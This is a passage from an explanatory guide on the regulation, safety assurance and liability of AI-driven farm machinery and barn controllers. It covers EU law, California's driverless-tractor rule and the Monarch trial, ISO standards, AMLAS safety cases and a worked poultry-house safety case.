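Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This option will be of little use until those standards are available and the delegated act has added most of the requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 also lets member states permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery, provided they first set detailed rules for the trials.

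### Tractors

The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors, although it covers machinery mounted on them. Tractors come under Regulation 167/2013, which uses type approval. A national authority approves a design after tests, and the manufacturer then certifies that each tractor it builds matches the approved design.

That regulation defines a tractor partly by its pulling power and by a maximum design speed of at least 6 km/h. A slow weeding robot therefore usually counts as machinery, while a driverless version of an ordinary tractor is usually still a tractor. Combine harvesters and self-propelled sprayers are generally machinery too, because pulling equipment is not their main function.

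Type approval gives tractors an independent check whatever software they use, but many of its technical rules are written for tractors with a driver who steers, brakes and looks out of the cab. A manufacturer whose design does not fit these rules can apply for a new-technology exemption by showing that the design is at least as safe. Approval under the ordinary rules is therefore not evidence that anyone has tested a machine-learning system that detects people.

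The tractor law, Regulation 167/2013, was already in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists it among the laws that the AI Act amended. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future tractor rules on AI safety components. The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026 but, unlike the machinery provision, sets no deadline for adopting such rules.

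### Greenhouse and barn controllers

AI can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the AI Act lists these uses, and its entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not food production. The Act takes its general definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers parts of the food sector, but the list of high-risk uses is narrower. Regulation 2026/1744 left that list unchanged.

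A controller that ventilates a barn or heats a greenhouse is therefore not high-risk merely because it helps produce food. Some cases are less clear. A safety component in a network that supplies irrigation water to hundreds of farms might come under "supply of water", and the boiler controls of a greenhouse that sells heat to a town might be high-risk for a similar reason. A controller that waters only its owner's crops is much less likely to qualify.

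The new definition of a safety component makes it harder to judge whether a controller is high-risk by the product route. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The European Union explains that software used only for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function. A model that chooses barn temperatures to improve growth appears to fit that exclusion. But its failure could kill the birds, which are property, so it might meet the second half of the definition. Even then, it would be high-risk by this route only if the product also needed a third-party assessment.

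An older animal-welfare law protects livestock in barns more than the AI Act does. Directive 98/58/EC requires a backup system and an alarm wherever animals depend on artificial ventilation. The farmer must test the alarm regularly and inspect essential automatic equipment at least once a day. These duties apply whether a thermostat or a neural network controls the ventilation, and they address the failures that caused many of the recorded poultry losses. Greenhouse growers have no comparable duty to protect their crops.

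### California's operator rule

EU worker-safety law requires employers to assess risks and provide suitable equipment, but it has no general rule that a person must ride on a tractor. California has had one since about 1960, and its present wording dates from 1977, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022). Eric Berg was a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, the state's worker-safety agency.

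Section 3441(b) requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if suitable controls are within reach. A furrow-guided machine may run without a rider at up to 2 mph (3.2 km/h) if someone stays within 10 feet of the controls and can see the machine's path.

Farm vehicles still endanger people on foot, although a driver can at least see a worker stumble. Berg points out that crews harvesting lettuce and broccoli walk beside tractors and trailers that can crush them.

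#### The first petition

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned for a change to a Cal/OSHA regulation that would allow autonomous farm equipment. The association complained that the existing rule would cancel many of the equipment's benefits, according to ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation*. Cal/OSHA replied that the rule applied only when workers were in the field.

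California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's worker-safety rules, refused the petition on 16 May 2019. Cal/OSHA had found too few studies of whether the equipment was safe. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, told the agency that automating farm equipment was not yet a solved problem.

#### The Monarch trial

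Cal/OSHA then tried to gather evidence. In August 2021, after 19 months of discussion, it granted the electric tractor maker Monarch and two vineyards a temporary experimental variance, which allowed them to depart from the rule during a trial. The variance covered three tractors, each with eight cameras and a neural network trained to recognise people.

The tractors could travel at no more than 5 km/h. They had to sound a warning when they detected someone 5 to 10 metres ahead, start braking when a person was within 5 metres in any direction, and stop before anyone came within about 2 metres. At full speed, a tractor would cover the 3 metres between the 5-metre and 2-metre limits in just over two seconds.

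In the first stage, a trained operator rode on each tractor, and in the second, the operator could supervise by video from elsewhere on the site. The vineyards had to post warning signs, and staff had to test the detection system every morning. Workers wore high-visibility vests and were not allowed to lie down or nap in the field. These precautions made the trial safer, but they also removed some of the hardest cases for a person detector.

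Monarch petitioned for a permanent change in December 2021, while the trial was still under way. It proposed allowing driverless tractors after two 500-hour stages without an accident or close call, with emergency-stop buttons and warning signs. It argued that its tractors would keep drivers away from pesticides and protect them from rollovers. The company reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries.

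Berg judged the data too limited to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. Applied to hours instead of seasons, the earlier calculation for a failure-free record gives a 95% upper bound on the injury rate $\lambda$ of

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{590}\approx0.0051\text{ per hour}$$

or one injury every 197 hours. The record therefore cannot rule out an unacceptable injury rate, and the hours with an operator on board say even less about what happens without one. The detection count does not help much either, because it includes only the people whom the system saw. To measure its miss rate, an observer would have to count everyone who was actually there.

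When Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial on 17 February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field where the tractors were running. This was prudent with an unproven machine, but it meant the trial could not show whether the tractor could avoid people, as it was supposed to.

#### The second refusal

Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board recommended an advisory committee to discuss detection standards, emergency stops, maintenance and supervision. The board instead refused the petition, concluding that new rules would be premature before the trial ended and that the existing rule was not ambiguous. The vote on 16 June 2022 was 4–3, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

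By then, Monarch claimed more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. That lowers the upper bound on the injury rate to about one every 430 hours, which is still far too high. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that some board members also doubted whether workers at the vineyards would feel free to report problems. Laura Stock, who trains workers in safety, thought they would be afraid to speak up. Barbara Burgel, an occupational health specialist, objected that Cal/OSHA had not made sure the trial included a unionised farm. Any close calls that workers did not report would be missing from Monarch's figures.

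#### Empty fields

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA issued a memo allowing driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone. The agency had interpreted the rule in much the same way in 2018, although Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* describes the memo as the agency dropping its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. The memo was still useful, because Berg had written in 2022 that any employer running a driverless tractor without a variance was breaking the rule.

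Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* explains that the memo suits GUSS's orchard sprayers. Workers already stay out of an orchard during spraying, and one person in a pickup at the edge can monitor up to eight machines. The memo does not help a grower who wants a driverless tractor to pull a trailer beside a harvest crew.

Small robots can also work at night. In 2026, Bonterra Organic Estates was using six robots, each weighing about 900 pounds (410 kg), to treat vines with ultraviolet light instead of sulphur. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that night work in an empty vineyard appeared to fit Cal/OSHA's interpretation, but the agency had not confirmed this to the newspaper.

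#### The advisory committee

The board set up an advisory committee in November 2024 and told it to plan how to collect data. Manufacturers, growers, unions, farmworker groups, regulators and engineers took part. They met three times, the last time in Salinas in August 2025.

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that the committee found almost no injury data, because accident records do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Board staff then offered four options:

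1. Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
3. Make Cal/OSHA approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now, and use the existing variance process.

Growers said the plan treated automation as a danger and ignored how it could protect workers from rollovers and pesticides. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it absurd that the ban applied on farms but not in parks, where similar machines run without a rider. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers, warned that approving each machine could overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor in agricultural technology, argued that startups that raise money every 18 months could not survive a wait of a year or more for permits.

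Rob Carrion, of the Operating Engineers union, wanted more information on accidents and near misses before the state relaxed the rule. Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed layers of protection, including design standards, risk assessments that involve users, and data collected over several seasons.

Growers often emphasised that driverless tractors remove the risk of a driver being thrown off. Worker advocates were more concerned about people on foot, who would no longer have a driver watching out for them. A driverless tractor could reduce injuries to drivers but increase injuries to people on foot, so a fair comparison has to count both.

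Miiller also complained that the rule prevents the trials that would show whether it is needed. A variance does permit trials, but Monarch is the only company known to have obtained one for a driverless tractor. Crash-test dummies could provide some of the evidence without endangering workers, especially on whether a detector finds a kneeling or partly hidden person. But they could not show how workers behave after several months beside a machine they have come to trust.

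#### The position in late 2026

Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Its variance was due to expire in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. The Mendocino Voice checked the board's agendas from January to August and found no item on autonomous farm equipment.

The operator rule had not changed by November. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* listed a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, but did not yet identify which section of the code might change. For now, a California grower can run a machine without a driver where no workers are exposed to it, but needs an operator at the controls or a variance where workers are exposed.

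### Federal law in the United States

Federal rules do not require an operator on a moving farm vehicle. In Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, one equipment maker said, "In every other state, we operate freely."

In those states, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act still requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Federal farm standards also cover rollover protection, machine guards and training for tractor operators. But no federal standard sets a distance at which a driverless tractor must stop for a person, so a manufacturer does not have to show the federal worker-safety agency that the machine can do this before selling it.

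Small farms receive even less oversight, because Congress has for many years barred OSHA from spending money to enforce its rules on most farms with ten or fewer employees. Safety on these farms depends heavily on what the manufacturer chose to test and what the buyer asked to see.

### ISO 18497 and ISO 25119

Manufacturers often cite two families of international standards. ISO 18497 covers the safety of automated farm machines as a whole, and ISO 25119 covers the electronics and software that perform their safety functions.

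Under the 2018 edition of ISO 18497, a machine must locate itself, stay within its working area and detect people and other obstacles. It must check that its hazard zone is clear before moving, then give an alarm and enter a safe state if an obstacle appears. An operator, on site or remote, must be able to supervise and stop it. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted that the 2018 edition sets no specific benchmarks. The four parts of the 2024 edition cover general design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification.

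A learned detector can pass a standard test and still fail to recognise people. A draft of the 2018 edition used a barrel-shaped object as its test obstacle. In 2016, Kim Steen and colleagues at Aarhus University trained a neural network that detected the barrel but ignored people in the same images. A test object is better suited to a sensor that responds to anything solid than to a network trained to recognise one particular object.

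Under ISO 25119, designers first rate each hazard by how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and how well someone could avoid the harm. From those ratings they derive a required agricultural performance level, from *a* to *e*, which determines how reliable the hardware must be and how strictly they must develop and test the software. Removing the driver can raise the required level because no one is in the cab to brake.

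This method works well for broken sensors, failed processors and programming errors. It is less suited to a neural network that runs as programmed on working hardware but fails to recognise a picker kneeling in tall crops. The car industry uses another standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. A farm-machine maker could borrow its approach, but would still need images covering the crops, seasons and working postures its machines will encounter.

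Both farm standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, a machine that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the law only if the Official Journal cites that standard, and only for the requirements the standard covers. In California, meeting ISO 18497 does not exempt a tractor from the operator rule, although the Farm Bureau wants the state to accept machines that meet international standards. A buyer should ask which edition of a standard the manufacturer used and which safety functions the assessment covered.

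## Building a safety case and assigning responsibility

When a learned controller is ready for approval, its supplier may have a hazard analysis, field results, fault tests and compliance documents, but somebody still has to decide whether these show that the system is safe. Engineers set out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades. None of the laws described above requires one for a farm controller, so a buyer usually has to ask for it.

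### The parts of a safety case

Every safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the backup thermostat will get the fans running before the air in this house reaches 36 °C". The context is the particular house, its fans and the number of birds. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, which here relies on the earlier calculation that a 32 °C trigger leaves enough time for the fans to start. The evidence is a record of timed tests. The case also lists doubts, for example that technicians ran every test in an empty house.

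Writing down the safety argument exposes evidence that is true but irrelevant. For example, two hundred successful fan tests show little about how the fans would behave in a power cut if the mains supply was on during every test.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, which together produce 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The stages can be illustrated with a model that predicts the temperature in a broiler house 15 minutes ahead and a fixed rule that converts the prediction into the number of fans to run.

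1. Scoping. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet. A separate thermostat reduces the model's share. So can a person who supervises it, but the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.
2. Requirements. The team turns "don't let the birds overheat" into something measurable, such as "when the house is above 28 °C, no more than one prediction in 1,000 may be over 1 °C too low". A prediction that is too high only wastes electricity, so it can have a looser limit. AMLAS always asks for robustness as well, for instance to a dusty probe.
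3. Data. The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collects three separate sets. Developers use the first to build the model and the second to test it. They never see the third, which concentrates on difficult conditions.
4. Learning. Developers train several candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and select one.
5. Verification. The chosen model has to meet the requirements on the third dataset.
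6. Deployment. The team installs the model on the real computer with real sensors, and tests the combination.

A failure at any stage can mean the team has to return to an earlier one. Collecting complete data is usually impossible. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system that reads 43 types of road sign can encounter 16,856 combinations of sign, weather, time of day and obstruction. The team has to identify which combinations are missing from its data and explain why those gaps are acceptable.

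AMLAS covers only the model. It assumes that somebody else has set the right safety requirements for the whole system, which in a poultry house includes the generator and the alarm. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. A team using reinforcement learning can follow AMLAS's advice on requirements and data, but must add tests in which the controller's decisions affect what happens next.

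### What assurance studies of farm robots have covered

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of a car's pedestrian braking system. Equally complete published safety cases for farm robots are hard to find. The closest work concerns a robot that treats strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light, which kills mildew but can injure people's eyes.

Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, modelled one hazard, in which a person approaches from the side while the robot moves between rows. They counted anyone who came within 3 metres as injured. Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. A mediocre detector, which found people 40% of the time beyond 7 metres and 70% of the time between 3 and 7 metres, cut the risk about tenfold. A detector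 that was right 99% of the time cut it about a hundredfold. Making people more aware of the danger helped, but not enough on its own.

The probabilities in that model for how people behave and how well the detector works are assumptions. In this type of model, a person the camera has just missed is no harder to detect at the next step. But a real camera may keep missing a worker who is kneeling behind a crate, so the true benefit of a detector could be much smaller.

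A later study, *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025), specifies how the robot's safety controller must respond to each detection and describes how to check the controller's design mathematically. If an untrained person is 3 to 7 metres away, the robot must stop and switch off the lamp. For a trained worker at that distance, it only slows down and sounds a warning. If the detector misclassified a visitor as a trained worker, the controller would therefore leave the lamp on, even though it was following its rules correctly. The detector's 94% accuracy exceeds the study's 70% threshold, but it was measured in indoor laboratory tests and provides little evidence of how well the detector would work on people in a dark polytunnel.

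Other projects provide parts of a safety case. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a 1.9-tonne orchard robot whose designers used a general machine-safety standard because no suitable farm standard existed at the time. They also found that safety systems for industrial vehicles could not cope with varied orchard conditions. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025) requires a robot to pass separate tests of detecting people and obstacles before it is tested on stopping for them. ARRNet's picking test, *Robot Arm* (2025), uses plastic strawberries indoors and measures speed and precision, so a good score is not evidence of safety.

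*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) criticises AI assurance for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting the people and organisations around the system. The strawberry studies represent people only as figures who approach a robot, and do not cover who trains the night staff or who can stop the work.

### A safety case for a poultry-house controller

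The temperature-predicting controller described earlier can serve as a worked example, with the same operating envelope and an independent thermostat as its safety layer. The supplier's top claim might be that, within this envelope, the controller will cause the loss of no more than one house in 5,000 a year. The poultry losses that Alabama Extension recorded amount to about one house in 520 a year from all causes except disease, so a controller that met this claim would add at most about a tenth to that risk.

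| Subclaim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the analysis covers every command that could seriously harm birds or staff | Hazard tables reviewed by a grower, a vet and an electrician | Poor air can harm birds slowly, and few houses measure ammonia continuously |
| Authority: the model cannot block emergency cooling or cut ventilation below the timed minimum | Wiring diagram, worst-command test and thermostat tests on mains and generator power | The thermostat and the model use the same fans |
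| Testing: the controller works on farms and in years absent from its training data | Three years of results from four held-out farms, and fault tests in an empty house | Only three summers, with no day above 33 °C |
| Monitoring: people or equipment will respond to a failure before birds die | Alarm records and unannounced drills | Holiday staff may respond more slowly |
| Security: an intruder who takes over the model cannot disable the thermostat | Failed attempts from the supplier's most powerful remote account | A technician could later add a network connection |

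The annual risk from the controller's mistakes is roughly

$$r=d\times f$$

where $d$ is how many times a year the thermostat has to rescue a house from the controller, and $f$ is the chance that the thermostat fails when needed. If $f$ is 1 in 300 and each house needs one rescue a year, the controller will destroy one house in 300 a year. That is worse than the existing risk from all causes, so even a good safety layer cannot make up for a controller that often needs it. To meet the top claim, a house must need rescuing no more than once in about 17 years.

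A company can measure $f$ fairly quickly. About 900 successful tests in a row would support a figure of 1 in 300, and a company with 40 houses could run these in 23 weeks by testing each thermostat weekly. Measuring $d$ is much harder. It would take about 50 independent house-years without a rescue, and houses observed over the same three summers provide far fewer independent house-years than their number suggests. The safety case is therefore weakest on how the controller behaves in unusual heat.

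#### One version to accept and one to refuse

A reviewer should accept this case for a limited trial. The supplier asks to run two houses for a year, within the envelope, with a person nearby on hot days. The thermostat has passed its tests on both power supplies, and each doubt in the table has a named person responsible for it. The evidence does not yet establish the 1-in-5,000 claim, but it shows that a mistake is likely to be caught and would affect at most two houses. Approval for all 40 houses would require evidence from more summers.

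Another supplier might offer a controller that has run 20 houses for a year without losing one. Its temperature predictions are more accurate, and the birds in those houses gained more weight. The supplier says it suits any modern house and lists no doubts. The overheating alarm runs on the controller's own computer, and the supplier can change every limit over the internet.

The reviewer should refuse that version, even though it may contain the better model. A year without a loss in 20 houses is almost no evidence of safety, as with the ten-house record discussed earlier, and one crash could stop both the fans and the alarm. Moving the alarm to a separate device would fix the second problem, but the supplier would still need to define the conditions in which the controller works and test it in them.

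### Questions for a reviewer

The reviewer should be someone who gains nothing from the sale, such as another farm's engineer or an insurer's surveyor. Any one answer in the right-hand column is enough to stop approval until somebody fixes the problem.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Where does the safety claim stop applying? | "It works in any modern house" |
| What prevents the fastest serious harm if nobody is there? | A phone alarm |
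| Can the controller delay or disable the safety layer? | Yes, or nobody has tried |
| Which farms and years did you keep out of training? | None |
| What was the worst result on any one farm? | The supplier has only an average |
| How often did the safety layer intervene, and why? | Nobody kept a record |
| What happens if a sensor, the internet or mains power fails? | Nobody has tested all three on the real equipment |
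| Who can change the model or its limits? | The supplier, without the farm's agreement |
| How long does the slowest person on duty take to restore safe conditions? | Longer than the time to harm, with no automatic protection |
| Who can switch the controller off, and what would make them do it? | Nobody has decided |

### Staged release by season

The release stages described earlier need criteria that a controller cannot meet in a mild year. A summer should count only if it includes, say, ten days within 3 °C of the envelope's upper limit while full-grown birds are in the house. A winter should count only if young chicks are in the house during the coldest weeks.

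| Stage | Entry | Exit | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Fault tests passed in an empty house | One full summer and winter, with every large disagreement with the old controller explained | The model or sensors change |
| Advice | Staff trained to question the advice | One summer flock and one winter flock, with no dangerous advice | Staff stop checking the advice |
| Narrow targets in two houses | Thermostats tested on mains and generator power | One full summer and winter without a rescue, and deaths no higher than in paired houses | The safety layer has to correct the controller |
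| Wider targets in eight houses | Rollback practised | Another full summer and winter | A rescue occurs, or alarms exceed what staff can answer |

This takes about four years, which may be too long for a young company. Its earlier trials can replace the first stage if they used the same model in similar houses, but testing in more houses does not make up for a summer without trials.

### Who is responsible for what

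Here, "integrator" means the firm that connects the equipment and software on site. In the poultry industry, the word often refers to the company that owns the birds and pays growers to raise them.

| Party | Main responsibility | What it should hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | Fans, sensors and the safety layer work as specified | Test results and safe operating limits |
| Software supplier | The model works within the operating envelope, and updates do not change that unannounced | The safety case for the model, and a record of each version |
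| Integrator | The parts work together in this house | Signed results of fault tests on site |
| Adviser | Advice suits this farm, and the adviser discloses any commission | Written reasons for the recommendation |
| Farmer | Staff stay within the envelope, maintain equipment and practise taking over | Maintenance, drill and incident records |

Problems arise where these jobs meet if each party assumes that another has tested the connection. One named person should therefore sign off the complete system. A legal commentary published by Mondaq recommends deciding in advance which settings the software may change on its own, such as small irrigation flows, and which need a person's approval, such as a map of where to spray chemicals. It also notes that, under US pesticide law, the applicator remains responsible for complying with the rules even when following an AI recommendation.

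The contract should state the operating envelope as a promise about performance. It should also give the farm its own copy of the controller's logs after an incident, because otherwise the only evidence may be on the supplier's server. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. With an annual fee of $3,000, that cap would not cover the $9,360 in pay that a grower loses with one house, and the birds' owner would lose far more.

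Insurance can fill some of that gap, but the farm should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers deaths caused by a software error, an update or a cyberattack. A policy may also require regular alarm and generator tests. If a grower owns the house and a poultry company owns the flock, each needs cover for its own loss. Mondaq reports that commercial insurers are pressing farmers to document the data their systems use. A short safety case would help meet that demand, though there is little public evidence that it lowers premiums.

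### Liability in Europe and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while older equipment stays under the previous rules. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software provided as a service and AI systems among the products covered.

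Victims must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. While a maker controls the software, it can also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a needed security update. It cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

The directive offers much less protection for a farm's own losses, because it compensates people rather than companies and excludes property used only for business. A farmer whose commercial flock dies will therefore usually have to rely on the contract or other national law.

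Liability law in the United States varies by state. Courts used to treat stand-alone software as outside product liability, but Mondaq cites two recent cases, one against a chatbot company and one against social media companies, in which judges let product liability claims proceed. Neither case concerned farm equipment, and letting a claim proceed does not establish that the software was defective.

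| Loss | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Claim against the maker if a defect caused the injury | Usually workers' compensation, and possibly a claim against the maker |
| A commercial flock dies | Not covered | Contract or warranty claim, and in some states a claim for damaged property |
| A tractor does not drive itself as promised | Not covered | Contract or warranty claim |

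In both Europe and the United States, if a machine fails to do its job but harms nobody, the buyer's legal claim depends mainly on what the seller promised.

### The dispute over Monarch's tractors

Monarch, the company behind the California driverless-tractor trial, faced several lawsuits over such promises. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer, bought ten of its tractors from early 2024 for between $750,000 and $800,000. Burks sued in state court in September 2025, and the case later moved to federal court, according to EVMagz. The dealer alleges that Monarch described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", Farm Equipment reports. It also alleges that Monarch's sales staff later admitted, verbally and in writing, that the tractors could not operate autonomously indoors.

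Two dealers in Washington State sued Monarch in December 2025. One alleged that the company's tractors could not operate autonomously in the way Monarch had represented (Adlin, 2025, *Monarch Overhyped 'Driver-Optional' Tractors, Ex-Dealer Says*). Monarch denied the allegations in all three cases (Pleasanton Weekly, 2026). Its lawyers then withdrew, saying that the company would no longer pay them. None of these reports mentions a court ruling on whether the dealers' claims are true.

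Praveen Penmetsa, Monarch's chief executive, declined to discuss the lawsuits but defended the technology in AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*. He cited more than 500 machines, over 130,000 hours of customer use, and driverless work such as pushing feed on dairy farms. He conceded that each type of farm had taken "a huge amount of effort to automate". But a grower told Farm Equipment that the tractor hit his vines while following rows automatically and that he could never use it without a driver.

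These accounts can be partly compatible, because a tractor may drive itself well in one dairy and badly in a vineyard. A buyer should therefore ask the seller to replace "autonomous" with a list of tasks and conditions. For example, the seller might promise that the tractor will follow vine rows in daylight at 5 km/h, turn at the end of each row without help, and need a person to take over no more than once in ten hours. The seller should support this with a record of driverless hours on that task, including every takeover. Total hours of customer use are weaker evidence because they may include hours with someone driving.

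A demonstration video shows only one successful run. Before making the final payment, the buyer should test the tractor for several days on the farm's steepest and dustiest ground, and have a written right to return it if it fails.

That right is useful only if the company can honor it. Monarch stopped operating, and Thorpe's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* describes a reported sale of its technology to Caterpillar that neither company had confirmed. A company that buys technology does not necessarily take over the seller's warranties. An article from the dealers' association in *Farm Equipment* explains that American dealer laws often require a manufacturer to buy back unsold stock. Those laws do not protect farmers. A farmer buying from a young company can hold back part of the price until the first season ends, and should check which functions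 will still work if the company's servers shut down.

### Cost and paperwork

An expensive safety case can still miss a serious hazard. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that the review blamed for the accident.

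The offshore oil industry offers more encouraging but less clear evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and serious gas leaks later became less common. Britain also changed the regulator and the technical rules, so nobody can credit the improvement to safety cases alone. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has argued that people asked to prove a system safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Asking a reviewer to look for reasons to reject the safety case helps counter that tendency.

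Haddon-Cave wanted to make safety cases shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk, not to abandon them. For farms, the supplier can write the technical case once and spread its cost across the houses it covers. In an invented example, a $200,000 case covering 1,000 houses would cost $200 per house. An annual generator service costs about $850. The cost per house would be much higher for a supplier with only ten customers.

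A small farm then needs about one page of its own, which might read:

- The controller may run house 2 when it is between −5 and 33 °C outside and the birds are 14 to 42 days old.
- If it fails, the separate thermostat starts every fan at 32 °C.
- We test the thermostat every Monday, and once a month with the mains power off.
- We switch to the old controller if the two temperature probes differ by more than 1 °C, or after any update we did not approve.
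- Our main doubt is a heatwave with full-grown birds, so somebody stays on the farm on those days.

The person on duty should be able to find this page at night and act on it without calling the supplier. If the Monday tests stop, the farm no longer has evidence for the second line and should return to the old controller until somebody tests the thermostat again.
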